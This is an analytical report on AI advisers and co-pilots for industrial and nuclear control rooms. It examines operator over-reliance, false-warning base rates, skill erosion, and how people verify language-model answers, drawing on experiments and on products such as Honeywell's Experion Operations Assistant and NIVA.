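### Was it over-reliance?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people with the adviser relied on it too much, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but understood the situation better. The experiment could not test this properly, because the researchers apparently never made the adviser give wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the learned controller's values as "ideally optimal" and judged the participants against them.

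The adviser made two brief mistakes. When the nitrogen supply failed, it first attributed the problem to the control valve, and identified the supply as the cause only after checking again ten seconds later. In the third scenario, it first recommended manual control, which did not work, and then told participants to call the supervisor. It corrected both mistakes itself, so participants did not have to catch them.

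Eye tracking showed that, during the main alarm, participants who used the adviser looked more at the suggestion box than at the procedures. They also opened fewer mimics. This could be automation complacency, but people who already know where the fault is have less reason to search for it.

Amazu and colleagues observed that many adviser users preferred the screen procedures, and that some turned to the adviser only when they were running out of time. Others tried to follow both, thought the two sources contradicted each other and stopped using the adviser. Since its advice was generally sound, this was disuse. Comparing two sets of instructions may also have lowered SPAM scores by leaving people less attention for the plant.

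Abbas and colleagues found that participants whose settings were closer to the recommended values had higher awareness (SPAM) scores, as did those who acknowledged more suggestions. If over-reliance had reduced awareness, these participants should have had the lowest scores, but this is only weak evidence against over-reliance. Abbas and colleagues do not list either link among the results that were significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons. People who understood the plant may simply have been better at carrying out the advice. People who had read the suggestions also had an advantage in answering the questions, because two of the three were about the adviser.

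Trust scores are also inconclusive. One participant who failed after using the screen procedures instead of the adviser gave the adviser a higher trust score than another participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first participant thought the advice would have worked better. A trust score given after a failure may therefore reflect regret at not having relied on the system.

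The unequal questions and timing most likely exaggerated a real but smaller loss of awareness. A person who receives the answer early has less reason to explore the plant, and so learns less about it. That would matter if the adviser later failed, even if following it had been reasonable until then.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would ask everyone the same questions at the same points in the fault, such as one minute after the first alarm. Someone who did not know which group each participant was in would score the answers. If the difference disappeared, the original result would have come from the questions or their timing.

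A third group should receive an early warning without a diagnosis or recommendation. If this group acted as fast as the adviser users and understood the plant better, designers could keep much of the adviser's benefit by giving the warning first and the diagnosis later.

A test of over-reliance would have to include at least one wrong diagnosis, after enough correct ones for people to get used to the adviser. For instance, the adviser could diagnose a pressure controller fault when the nitrogen supply was empty and the supply gauge showed it. People who relied too much on the adviser would act on the diagnosis without opening the gauge reading, or would open it and explain it away. People who had merely explored less would be slower to find the real cause, but would reject the diagnosis once they saw the gauge. Participants should also do a run with the adviser switched off, to show how well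 they could diagnose a fault alone. Half of them should do that run before the wrong diagnosis, because the AutoCAMS experiments showed that one failure changes how people check afterwards.

Such an experiment would need more people than the original. If 20 per cent of people without the adviser wrongly blamed the pressure controller, and 50 per cent of adviser users followed the wrong diagnosis, it would take about 40 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even that large a difference. Few plants could spare so many operators, so researchers might begin with students and then repeat the most informative runs with a smaller number of experienced crews.

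### Alarm priorities and screen procedures

The two groups were among four in a larger project with 92 participants. One group had unsorted alarms and paper procedures. Another had colour-coded alarm priorities and paper procedures. A third had the same priorities with on-screen procedures, and the last had the third group's setup plus the adviser.

Prioritising alarms made a clear difference. According to Amazu and colleagues, people with unsorted alarms picked the critical one by trial and error, reacted and responded more slowly than the other groups, and opened more mimics than they needed. Some followed the wrong procedure until it failed. Colour-coding alarms by priority is much cheaper than an AI adviser and doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis, so a plant should do it first.

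It was not enough in the third scenario, however. The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them focused on it exclusively. A co-pilot that identifies the most important alarm may also fail to keep operators focused on it if the others keep sounding.

The benefit of moving the procedures from paper to screen was less clear. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, found that people with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated their procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups did. These ratings do not show which format works better, but they give no reason to assume that it is the screen. Participants using the screen version still had to search for the right procedure, and Amazu and colleagues recommend opening it automatically when an operator double-clicks an alarm. They also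 recommend that procedures state exact waiting times, because people who were told to wait, but not for how long, were tempted to act too soon.

Small details of the interface affected what participants did. One participant tried to close a mimic and pressed the emergency shutdown button instead, because both buttons were blue. Several adviser users did not notice a new suggestion straight away. Participants also often forgot to press the button that acknowledged a suggestion, so the number of acknowledgements is a poor measure of how much people used the adviser.

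Amazu and colleagues also propose hiding the suggestions until an operator asks for them, so that operators use their own judgement first. In the tank scenarios, this could remove the adviser's main advantage, its early warning, unless the designer hid only the diagnosis.

### Predicting who will fail

Abbas and colleagues also tried to predict during a run whether a participant would fail. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a stream of data comes from a few unobserved states. Each state tends to produce its own pattern of data and has a certain chance of changing into another. The inputs were plant readings, alarms and actions such as opening a procedure or switching a valve to manual.

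The model had three states, one of which appeared in the runs of people who failed. Abbas and colleagues report that its predictions were 95.8 per cent accurate for the third scenario, often well before the failure. If the figure counts participants, it would correspond to 46 correct predictions out of 48. But they do not describe testing the model on people whose data was not used to fit it. A model with many adjustable settings can fit a few dozen runs well and still predict new ones badly.

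The model may also have predicted the plant's behaviour more than the operator's. Its inputs included process readings, and a rising reactor temperature is an obvious sign that the reactor may overheat. To show that data on operator behaviour improves the predictions, the researchers would need to compare the model with one that uses only plant readings. Logged behaviour is also ambiguous, as the project's earlier findings on opened mimics showed.

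Eye-movement data are even less ready for this use. Participants with the adviser looked at each point for longer, made smaller and slower eye movements, and had smaller pupils. Abbas and colleagues take this as a sign of more focused attention and perhaps an easier task. It could also mean that these participants were reading text in the suggestion box while the others scanned the screens. The prediction model did not use eye data, and the first 20 participants had no eye recordings.

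Abbas and colleagues suggest using such predictions to decide when to offer more help, alert a supervisor or ask permission to automate the recovery. False alarms would be a problem even if the reported accuracy held up in a real plant. Suppose operators fail in one upset out of 20, and the model is right 95.8 per cent of the time for both failures and successes. In 1,000 upsets it would flag about 48 of the 50 failures, but also about 40 of the 950 successes. Nearly half the warnings would concern operators who were about to recover the plant by themselves, and a message offering to take over would interrupt them at the busiest point of the upset.

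## A commercial alarm assistant: Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant

False warnings are as much a problem for co-pilots that predict upsets in the plant itself, and at least one is now on sale. Honeywell, an American maker of control systems, launched the Experion Operations Assistant in March 2026 after pilot projects with the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. It forecasts events before an alarm sounds and suggests how to respond to alarms. Honeywell and its customers have published some of its successes, but not how often its warnings are false.

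### What the operator sees

The assistant runs on Honeywell's distributed control system and combines stored plant data with live readings. According to Honeywell (2026), it captures site-specific knowledge and uses language models to analyse the data and warn operators of approaching problems.

Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* (2024), a trade magazine's report of a Honeywell presentation, describes a display with a watchlist that shows the current state of the process and a "runway" along the bottom of the screen that shows what is coming in the next few hours. When an alarm sounds, the assistant searches past data for a similar pattern of alarms and lists what operators did in response. The operator can start one of these actions with a single click or type a question to a chat agent. The assistant also logs the event and drafts a handover report for the next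 shift.

At the methanol tank, an operator would need one click to accept a suggestion to switch the nitrogen valve to manual, and probably several to check that suggestion against the flow trend and the supply pressure.

Honeywell's 2025 brochure *Experion Operations Assistant* describes a safeguard in which a senior operator or other expert reviews each analysis and recommended action, and the console shows only approved ones. This should keep invented instructions off the screen. But the expert approves a response to a type of alarm in advance, so the operator still has to decide whether it fits the current upset, and the expert can't approve live forecasts in advance.

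The brochure also describes a dashboard for managers, which compares operators' performance with the plant's best past results. A manager who used it to reward fast responses would also reward operators who skipped checks.

### Learning from Chevron's old alarms

Honeywell (2024) announced its work with Chevron on alarm guidance in October 2024. Amit Jain, a process control engineer at Chevron, described the method the following June in Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge* (2025). Chevron wanted to learn from five to ten years of alarms, operators' actions and their outcomes. Machine learning alone produced "a lot of hallucinations", because several things are always happening in a plant at once. If an operator opened a valve two minutes after an alarm, the model could not determine whether the operator was responding to the alarm or to something elsewhere.

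Chevron and Honeywell therefore built a knowledge graph, a map of how the equipment, the control system and the safety procedures are connected. The software can use it to discount an action on equipment unconnected to the alarm. People review the resulting library of responses before operators see it.

The graph helps match actions with alarms, but it can't show that an action worked. If a pressure often recovers by itself, whatever operators usually do in the meantime will appear to have fixed it. Rare faults also leave few examples, so the library is probably most dependable for common alarms, which experienced operators already know how to handle.

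### A coker in Texas

TotalEnergies tested the assistant at its Port Arthur refinery on a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy leftover oil until it breaks down into lighter products. The unit needs a steady supply of high-pressure steam. If the pressure dips, a compressor can trip, and the refinery may have to shut down equipment and burn off gas. With a few minutes' warning, operators can cut the steam to less important equipment first.

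Honeywell (2025) reported in November that the assistant had forecast five potential events, an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. The refinery's general manager, Raphael Duflos, said it "could contribute to safer operations". Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the site, gave a fuller account in Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026).

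| Use | What Klein reported | Outcome by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting dips in steam pressure | Warnings 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before; operators acted on at least two | Project closed after a year |
| Predicting when to switch coke drums | 75 per cent accuracy | Dropped |
| Predicting when to clean coke from heater tubes | About 75 per cent accuracy | Considered promising |
| Alarm guidance | Covers more than 300 measurement and control points | Still under evaluation |

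The drum and heater models had similar accuracy, but TotalEnergies dropped the drum model because drum switching also depends on conditions outside the model. The heater model may be more useful because operators plan the cleaning over a cycle of about a month and get a new forecast every two hours, so they can correct an early mistake.

Klein spoke at Honeywell's user conference about a project the two companies had developed together. Even so, the talk is better evidence than the press releases because Klein described a failure. Klein had been pessimistic about AI in the control room and came to think there was room for it on the coker's console, though "it's not plug-and-play". Two alerts that operators acted on are too few to show how much the assistant reduced trips or flaring.

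### The figures that are missing

At the launch, Honeywell said that the assistant had predicted events an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm would have sounded. The figure is the company's own and covers only events that the assistant predicted. Some warnings may also have come too late to use, since an average of eight minutes could combine warnings of one minute and 15 minutes.

Neither Honeywell nor the pilot users have published how many false warnings the assistant gave, how many events it missed, or a full count of how operators responded. The lead time means little without the number of false warnings, because a designer can usually make a predictor warn earlier by having it react to weaker signs, which also makes it react to more disturbances that would have passed on their own.

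False warnings are hard to count once operators start acting on warnings. If an operator cuts the steam load and the pressure holds, either the action worked or the pressure would have held anyway. A plant can avoid this problem by running the predictor for a few months without showing its warnings to operators, then comparing the warnings with what happened.

### How a good predictor can usually be wrong

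Suppose a plant divides the running of a unit into 1,000 half-hour periods, and 10 of them precede an upset. A predictor catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 periods. The share of its warnings that are right is

true warnings ÷ all warnings = 9 ÷ (9 + 0.05 × 990) = 9 ÷ 58.5 = 15 per cent.

| | 5% of quiet periods flagged | 1% of quiet periods flagged |
|---|---|---|
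| Upsets caught | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False warnings | about 50 | about 10 |
| Warnings that are right | 15% | 48% |
| All periods classified correctly | 95.0% | 98.9% |

Even the better predictor's warnings are wrong slightly more often than right, because the base rate of upsets is low. Quiet periods outnumber periods with upsets by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more false warnings than the upsets produce correct ones. For three warnings in four to be right, the predictor could flag only three of the 990 quiet periods, or 0.3 per cent.

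The predictor in the last row never gives a warning, yet it would classify 99 per cent of the periods correctly, more than either of the other two. An accuracy figure therefore can't replace the missing counts.

A thousand half-hours make about 42 twelve-hour shifts, so one predictor with the higher error rate would give one or two warnings a shift, which an operator could easily look into. Twenty such predictors on the same console would give about 28 warnings a shift, of which 24 would be false.

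A warning that is right 15 per cent of the time can still be worth acting on. If cutting the steam load always prevents a compressor trip, doing so at every warning saves money on average when a trip costs more than about 6.5 times as much as the cut. Plant managers who have done this calculation could tell operators to respond to every such warning.

### When operators stop answering

Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for people's neglect of a system that often gives false alarms. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) found that people responded quickly when most warnings were true and usually slowly when few were. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the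 students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true.

Matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. Someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms will miss three-quarters of the real events and still waste effort on false ones. It is better to answer all of them or none, depending on the consequences of missing a real event and of answering a false alarm.

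In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) gave students tasks modelled on a chemical plant's control room. The students ordered chemicals while an alarm system flagged containers of product that seemed faulty. The system detected faults equally well for everyone, but the researchers varied how common faults were, so the share of true alarms ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. When only 10 per cent were true and students could not check them, they came to respond to only about 16 per cent of alarms. Operators can therefore come to ignore an alarm system on a unit that seldom has upsets, even if they would respond to the same system on a unit that often has them.

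In a second experiment, students could check the container's data in about eight seconds. Ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them and made the right decision about 98 per cent of the time. Nearly doubling the time needed for a check made little difference. But another group, who also had a third task to do, ignored most of the alarms when nine in ten were false.

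These results support putting the readings behind a forecast next to it on the runway. But they probably overstate the benefit, because the check in the experiments always gave the right answer. An operator who looks up the steam pressure ten minutes before a predicted dip may find it normal whether the forecast is right or wrong, so the operator needs to see the early signs the model used. Klein's team improved the steam model by adding inputs for how fast the pressure was changing, whether the change was speeding up and how far the pressure was from its limit, all of which a trend line can show.

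False alarms don't always have this effect. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers responded about equally often at different false alarm rates. A plant would therefore have to measure its own operators' responses.

### Advice that operators switch off

In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* (2026), Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, gave another reason for disuse. If operators cannot explain what a system is doing, he said, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because their job is to keep the plant safe and running. He was talking about AI advisers in general, at a conference held by Honeywell's competitor AspenTech. Dow had tried AspenTech's adviser on a couple of applications but had not yet given it to operators, so this is an experienced engineer's judgement,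 not a trial result.

The same engineer also worried about over-reliance. An operator who carries out a recommendation without knowing why the unit is underperforming may overlook a fouled heat exchanger or an instrument that is starting to plug. A plant could easily have both problems, with veterans switching the adviser off and newcomers following it without question.

Switching off unexplained advice is disuse only if the advice would have helped. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort faulty products from good ones. Some had an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time and better at the task than they were, but they relied on it too little. Students who learned after each decision whether they had been right trusted the aid more and used it better. Others followed an aid that was worse at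 the task than they were. Self-confidence did not affect reliance, which counts against the rule that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves.

An assistant could give operators similar feedback by listing last week's forecasts and what happened after each. They would then see its false warnings too, and might reasonably stop using the less accurate models.

Disuse is a risk, but nobody has counted how often either error occurs with these products, so it is unclear which is more common. Operators who ignore a co-pilot generally do about as well as they would have without one, whereas operators who follow a wrong diagnosis may do worse. Disuse becomes more dangerous if the plant has already cut staff or training because it expected operators to use the co-pilot.

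### Whether guided operators learn to diagnose

Honeywell expects early-career operators to gain the most. Control Global reported that, at the 2024 presentation, the company suggested immediate guidance could replace six months to a year of training by an experienced operator. Klein also thought the alarm guidance was most valuable for new operators, since experienced ones can often see an alarm coming. Ashcraft agreed that veterans gain less, because they often reach the same conclusion faster on their own.

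An operator who makes better decisions with the guidance may not have learned to make them alone. The evidence from process plants is mostly testimony about advanced process control, older software that continually adjusts many set values at once. Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer quoted in Chemical Processing, said that operators became rusty as this software took over. He compared two operators on the same type of unit. When a fan belt broke on a cooler, one foresaw that the software would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, and adjusted the software to hold the feed steady during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other faced an unexpected feed cut and could only say that the software had done it. The second operator may have been weaker to begin with, so the comparison doesn't establish that the software caused the difference. It does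 illustrate the understanding that operators could lose, which is knowing how the software will respond when something goes wrong.

Doctors who began using AI to find growths in the colon became about 20 per cent worse at finding them without it than they had been before, according to Bloomberg's *AI Eroded Doctors' Ability to Spot Cancer Within Months in Study* (2025). The study compared results over time, so other changes in the clinics could have contributed. Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that earlier generations of doctors learned by watching their seniors, who told them what to do. Honeywell's proposal would shorten that kind of apprenticeship.

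Unlike those doctors, a new operator has yet to acquire the skill. In a randomised experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, and were not significantly faster on average. The experiment had 52 participants, according to Scientific American. Finding errors in code is similar to diagnosing a plant fault, since both involve working back from a symptom to a cause, but a single programming exercise is far shorter than an operator's training.

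Scores also varied with how people used the AI. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that high scorers asked it conceptual questions or requested explanations, while low scorers let it do the work or find the errors. Participants chose how to use it, so the high scorers may have been more interested in learning. The alarm guidance could be used either way. A trainee can read about past upsets that might otherwise take years to encounter, or click the top action and return to the other screens.

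A plant should therefore not shorten supervised training because it has bought an assistant. Trainees could first learn to diagnose common faults without it. After that, whenever an alarm leaves time, they could name a cause before opening the guidance. Regular simulator tests with the assistant switched off would show whether they were learning. The assistant also depends on skilled operators, because it learned from experienced ones and needs experts to approve its advice. If the next generation of operators mostly follows the library, new records will mainly repeat its old answers, and fewer people will be able to recognise when an answer is out of date.

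### From advising to acting

In June 2026, Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, which includes the Operations Assistant and adds AI agents that can act on the operator's behalf (Honeywell, 2026). Honeywell demonstrated it at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi and said it would help less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's.

Honeywell's descriptions do not make it entirely clear whether the system needs the user's approval before it acts. Graeme Laycock, a Honeywell director quoted in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026), said that the system makes changes the user has approved, and that users can pause it to review what it is about to do. Requiring approval is management by consent, but relying on users to pause the system is closer to management by exception. A buyer would need to know which applies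 to each action.

Honeywell also expects the system to increase "the operator's scope of responsibilities". Its chief executive, Vimal Kapur, said in November 2026 that refineries and similar facilities run themselves perhaps 95 per cent of the time, and that the people who handle the exceptions can no longer keep up. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*, reports that Kapur's answer is to add AI on top of the existing automation. Bainbridge warned in 1983 about leaving operators only the exceptions. If each operator also takes on more equipment, they will receive more forecasts and have less time to check each one.

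## Language-model assistants in nuclear plants

The language-model assistants now offered to American nuclear plants mostly search documents, whereas Honeywell's assistant reads live data from the process it helps to run. The nuclear assistants have no link to the reactor controls. Researchers have also built prototypes that answer questions about live readings, which is closer to what a control-room operator would want from a co-pilot. Both the document-search assistants and the prototypes reply in sentences, and people find it hard to tell when those sentences are wrong.

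### NIVA and the records it searches

The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) became available across the US fleet on 18 August 2026. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), three industry groups chose Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, to develop it after a competition that began the year before. The groups were the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island to raise safety standards; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists INPO as the sponsor and EPRI as the project manager, with five power companies on the oversight committee.

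World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes the two assistants in the first release. The Knowledge Assistant answers questions from NRC guides and reports, INPO standards, trade association guidance and EPRI technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events and lets staff ask follow-up questions about the results. An engineer with a leaking valve could ask whether other plants had seen the same leak and how they repaired it.

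The industry has long needed a search like this. If a shared database had included a written account of the Davis-Besse valve failure, an engineer at another plant could have read about it before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Much of the other demand comes from paperwork. Nuclearn, another start-up, has more than 65 American partners, and its products help staff file documents with the government or look up how a plant solved earlier problems. IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that both companies' models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations", as quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time because of regulation and risk, according to a Chinese summary of the article, IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI*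 (2026).

NIVA therefore has no part in live reactor control, but it may soon influence what operators do. Atomic Canyon planned to pilot a troubleshooting assistant in late 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it will suggest which equipment may have failed and guide staff through a problem step by step. A person would still make every adjustment, but the assistant would be diagnosing a present fault, and participants in the AutoCAMS experiments often accepted that kind of advice without fully checking it.

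INPO, EPRI and their partners tested NIVA for six months before its launch. Early users included Constellation, which runs 21 reactors. The launch coverage gives no error rate, and Austin's slides from a March 2026 talk to an NRC symposium include a warning that every screenshot shows unverified output. EPRI has published one figure for a different system, which answers questions about dismantling old plants. Czeszumska (2026) reports in *AI in Action* that this system answered 80 per cent of questions chosen by experts correctly or partly correctly in an initial test. A "partly correct" answer could include the wrong valve number.

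### How the assistant finds a passage

NIVA uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that software finds relevant passages first and a language model then writes an answer from them. Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and looks for the closest passages, often with this measure:

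similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q and p are the lists of numbers for the question and the passage, q · p is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |q| and |p| are their lengths as vectors. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about a relief valve that stuck open becomes (0.8, 0.6), a report that a "pilot-operated valve failed to reseat" becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a note about a stuck valve in the car park's fire main becomes (0, 1). All three have a length of 1, so the question's similarity is 0.96 to the report and 0.60 to the note. The software picks the report, even though the note shares the word "stuck" with the question.

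NIVA uses Atomic Canyon's FERMI models to find records. The company used a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to train them on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents, so that they would recognise nuclear terms and abbreviations. This training makes NIVA more likely to find the right record, but the language model writes the answer in a separate step and may still misreport what the record says.

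Errors can enter at several points. The closest passage may concern another reactor design or an old version of a procedure. The language model may add a step that isn't in the passage, or leave out a condition such as "only with the pump stopped". If the relevant document isn't in the collection, the assistant may write a confident answer from the next best one.

### Why someone has to open the citation

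Each NIVA answer carries citations so staff can check it against the record. Anyone who reads the cited page can see whether a step was invented, but if nobody opens it, the citation may only make the answer look better supported than it is. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, note earlier research in which citations raised people's trust, sometimes too much.

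Suppose staff ask 1,000 questions and 50 of the answers are wrong. The cited page would reveal the error in 40 of these, but not in the other ten, because the page is out of date or the important document is missing. If staff open one citation in four, they will find about ten of the errors and accept the other 40 wrong answers. Even if they open every citation, they will accept ten wrong answers.

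Staff will probably open fewer citations as the assistant improves. Stein, in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, draws on evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work to argue that highly accurate systems lead experts to verify less and consider fewer explanations. The AutoCAMS experiments and the attention account of complacency are consistent with this. It may be reasonable to skip the citation when asking for the date of a standard. An error about a valve position during an upset has much more serious consequences, but the answer will look just as tidy.

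Designers can make claims easier to check by printing the cited sentence next to each one. EPRI's TroubleBot, a separate troubleshooting chatbot that its members can try, comes close to this. A user describes a fault and can upload drawings or manuals. The chatbot returns a table of evidence for and against possible explanations, with the document, page number and text for each item. Like the table of causes for the methanol tank, this table may omit the true cause.

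A plant could also count the citations people open. The software already has to record each click to display the page, so a manager could divide the number of answers whose source someone opened by the number of answers staff used in their work. This ratio would be a rough version of the AutoCAMS checking score, but it would not show whether the reader understood the page.

### Prototypes that read plant data

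Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, describe a rig at Texas A&M University that imitates a small reactor but uses no nuclear fuel. Electric heaters totalling 15.7 kilowatts warm the fluid in one loop, and two further loops carry the heat away. A digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real equipment, predicts what the rig will do next. An operator can type a question to a ChatGPT model. The model determines what information is required, calls software tools to read the sensors or the simulation, and writes an analysis with safety recommendations. Ordinary control equipment still handles the safety interlocks.

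Idaho National Laboratory's VIPER is closer to use in a plant, though it is a maintenance tool. It uses data from two plant sites in New Jersey to diagnose faults in the circulating water system, which cools the steam after it leaves the turbine. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that answer engineers' questions about a diagnosis, its confidence and the data behind it. One model can also read images, so an engineer can ask it to explain a graph on the screen.

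| | NIVA | VIPER | Texas A&M rig |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Industry guides and event records | Pump data, diagnoses and work orders | Live sensors and a simulation |
| Typical question | "Has this happened elsewhere?" | "Why does the model suspect fouling?" | "What is the loop doing now?" |
| Where people can check the answer | The cited page | Trends and past data in the same tool | The rig's own instruments |

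Live plant readings may change before the user finishes reading an answer based on them, unlike the documents behind a NIVA answer. A wrong answer about live data is also harder to trace afterwards, unless the software stores the exact readings the model received.

### One question in place of several screens

An operator who wants to know why the methanol tank is losing pressure may open the tank's mimic, the nitrogen trend and the alarm list. With a chat assistant that could read the plant's data, the operator might ask one question instead. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, call this a fundamental shift from the way operators work today, collecting the sensor readings themselves. Such assistants could save a lot of time. The owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California hopes to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power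 for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM.

But a person who opens three screens also sees things they weren't looking for, such as a pump running faster than usual. People who used the adviser in the formaldehyde experiment had lower SPAM scores. This result is hard to interpret, but it is a reason to test whether an operator who asks about one tank loses track of the others.

The operator also has to know what to ask. At Three Mile Island the crew believed that the loop held too much water, so they would probably have asked how to lower the pressurizer level. A document assistant could have accurately quoted and cited the right procedure for that, and the crew would have drained the loop with more confidence. They had little reason to ask whether the relief valve was open, because they had concluded from the indicator light that it was closed. An assistant that only answers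 questions cannot draw attention to a problem nobody suspects, as an alarm or overview display can, so it should supplement those displays.

Typing a question also takes time in the busiest minutes of an upset. Speech input would only partly solve this, because many people in the control room are already talking then.

### Sentences in place of trends

A trend line shows at a glance how fast the tank pressure is falling, whether the fall is speeding up and how far it is from the trip. The sentence "The tank pressure is 0.99 and falling" gives only the current value and its direction. A sentence with all three facts would take longer to read than the graph.

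A written answer also goes out of date while the operator reads it. The Texas A&M rig samples its most important readings ten times a second, so if an operator spends 20 seconds on an answer, the rig has taken 200 newer samples of each by the end. A trend display would have kept updating. An assistant could avoid most of this problem by showing the live trend next to its answer and marking when it took the readings.

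Words have an advantage when the reader doesn't know the display. A maintenance engineer who has never seen a plot of machine-learned feature weights may learn more from two sentences about it than from the plot. Control-room operators have read trends for years, so they need written explanations less. The case for trends is based on how the two formats work. A comparison during simulated upsets would be needed to measure how much time or understanding operators lose by reading text instead.

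### Wrong answers that read like right ones

A broken instrument is often easy to spot because its reading jumps, freezes or reaches an impossible value, like the angle of 74.5 degrees on the Ethiopian flight. A language model's wrong answers are harder to spot because they have the same grammar, layout and tone as its right ones. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) use the term "invisible failures" for plausible but incorrect answers that hide a model's lack of knowledge.

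The best evidence that people miss such errors comes from general questions, not plant operation. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and more so when its explanations were longer.

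The researchers used two measures. The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence in the model's answers and the model's confidence, which the researchers took from its internal probabilities. If the model's confidence averages 70 per cent and readers' confidence averages 85, the gap is 15 points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and readers' confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model's confidence averages 80 per cent when it is right and 50 when it is wrong, while readers' confidence averages 87 and 82. The model's internal probabilities then contain useful information about its errors that does not reach readers.

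Steyvers and colleagues tried to convey the model's internal confidence through the wording of its answers. When confidence was low, the answer began with a phrase such as "I am not sure the answer is A", with other phrases for medium and high confidence (UC Irvine, 2025). With this wording, both gaps narrowed.

This is a better result than in the vehicle experiment, where confidence labels did not help students tell good plans from bad. One likely reason is that those students could examine the plans themselves, whereas people who read an answer to a quiz question often have only the answer to go on. An operator is somewhere in between, with years of experience and many instruments but little time to look at them.

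The experiment measured people's confidence in the answers, not whether they would act on them. It still gives designers a sound reason to keep answers short, since extra sentences can persuade without adding evidence. It also supports stating doubt in words, as long as the model's internal confidence is a good guide to its accuracy on plant questions, which needs to be tested separately. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, describes ways to estimate the uncertainty of answers to nuclear questions. A common method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. But if the software retrieves the same outdated procedure each time, the answers may all agree and be wrong.

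Another idea is to mark doubt phrase by phrase. Do and Ostrand (2025) compared ways of showing how likely each part of an answer was to be factual. Participants preferred and trusted a version that coloured every phrase according to its score, and found its accuracy easier to check than that of plain text. VIPER's help screen uses similar shading. Its scores come from a method that splits an answer into single claims and tests whether the source supports each one:

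score = supported claims ÷ all claims

If an answer gives the pump to inspect, the hot bearing and its temperature, and the source supports two of these three claims, the score is 0.67. The average weights all claims equally, so an answer with nine correct background facts and the wrong pump would score 0.90. Colouring the individual claims is therefore more useful than the average score.

Participants in Do and Ostrand's study trusted the coloured answers more, which would be an improvement only if that trust was warranted. To find out, researchers would have to count how many wrong answers people accepted with and without the colours.

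### Sensitivity and the leaning to accept

Idaho National Laboratory has proposed a way to do that counting. Kovesdi, Yamani and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information*, suggest treating each answer as a signal that the user must classify. The answer is either correct or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. The percentages describe a hypothetical user.

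| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts it | Useful help: 90% | Over-reliance: 60% |
| User rejects it | Disuse: 10% | Error caught: 40% |

The formulas are the ones from the vehicle experiment. With H = 0.90 and F = 0.60:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.60) = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

c = −½ × (1.28 + 0.25) = −0.77

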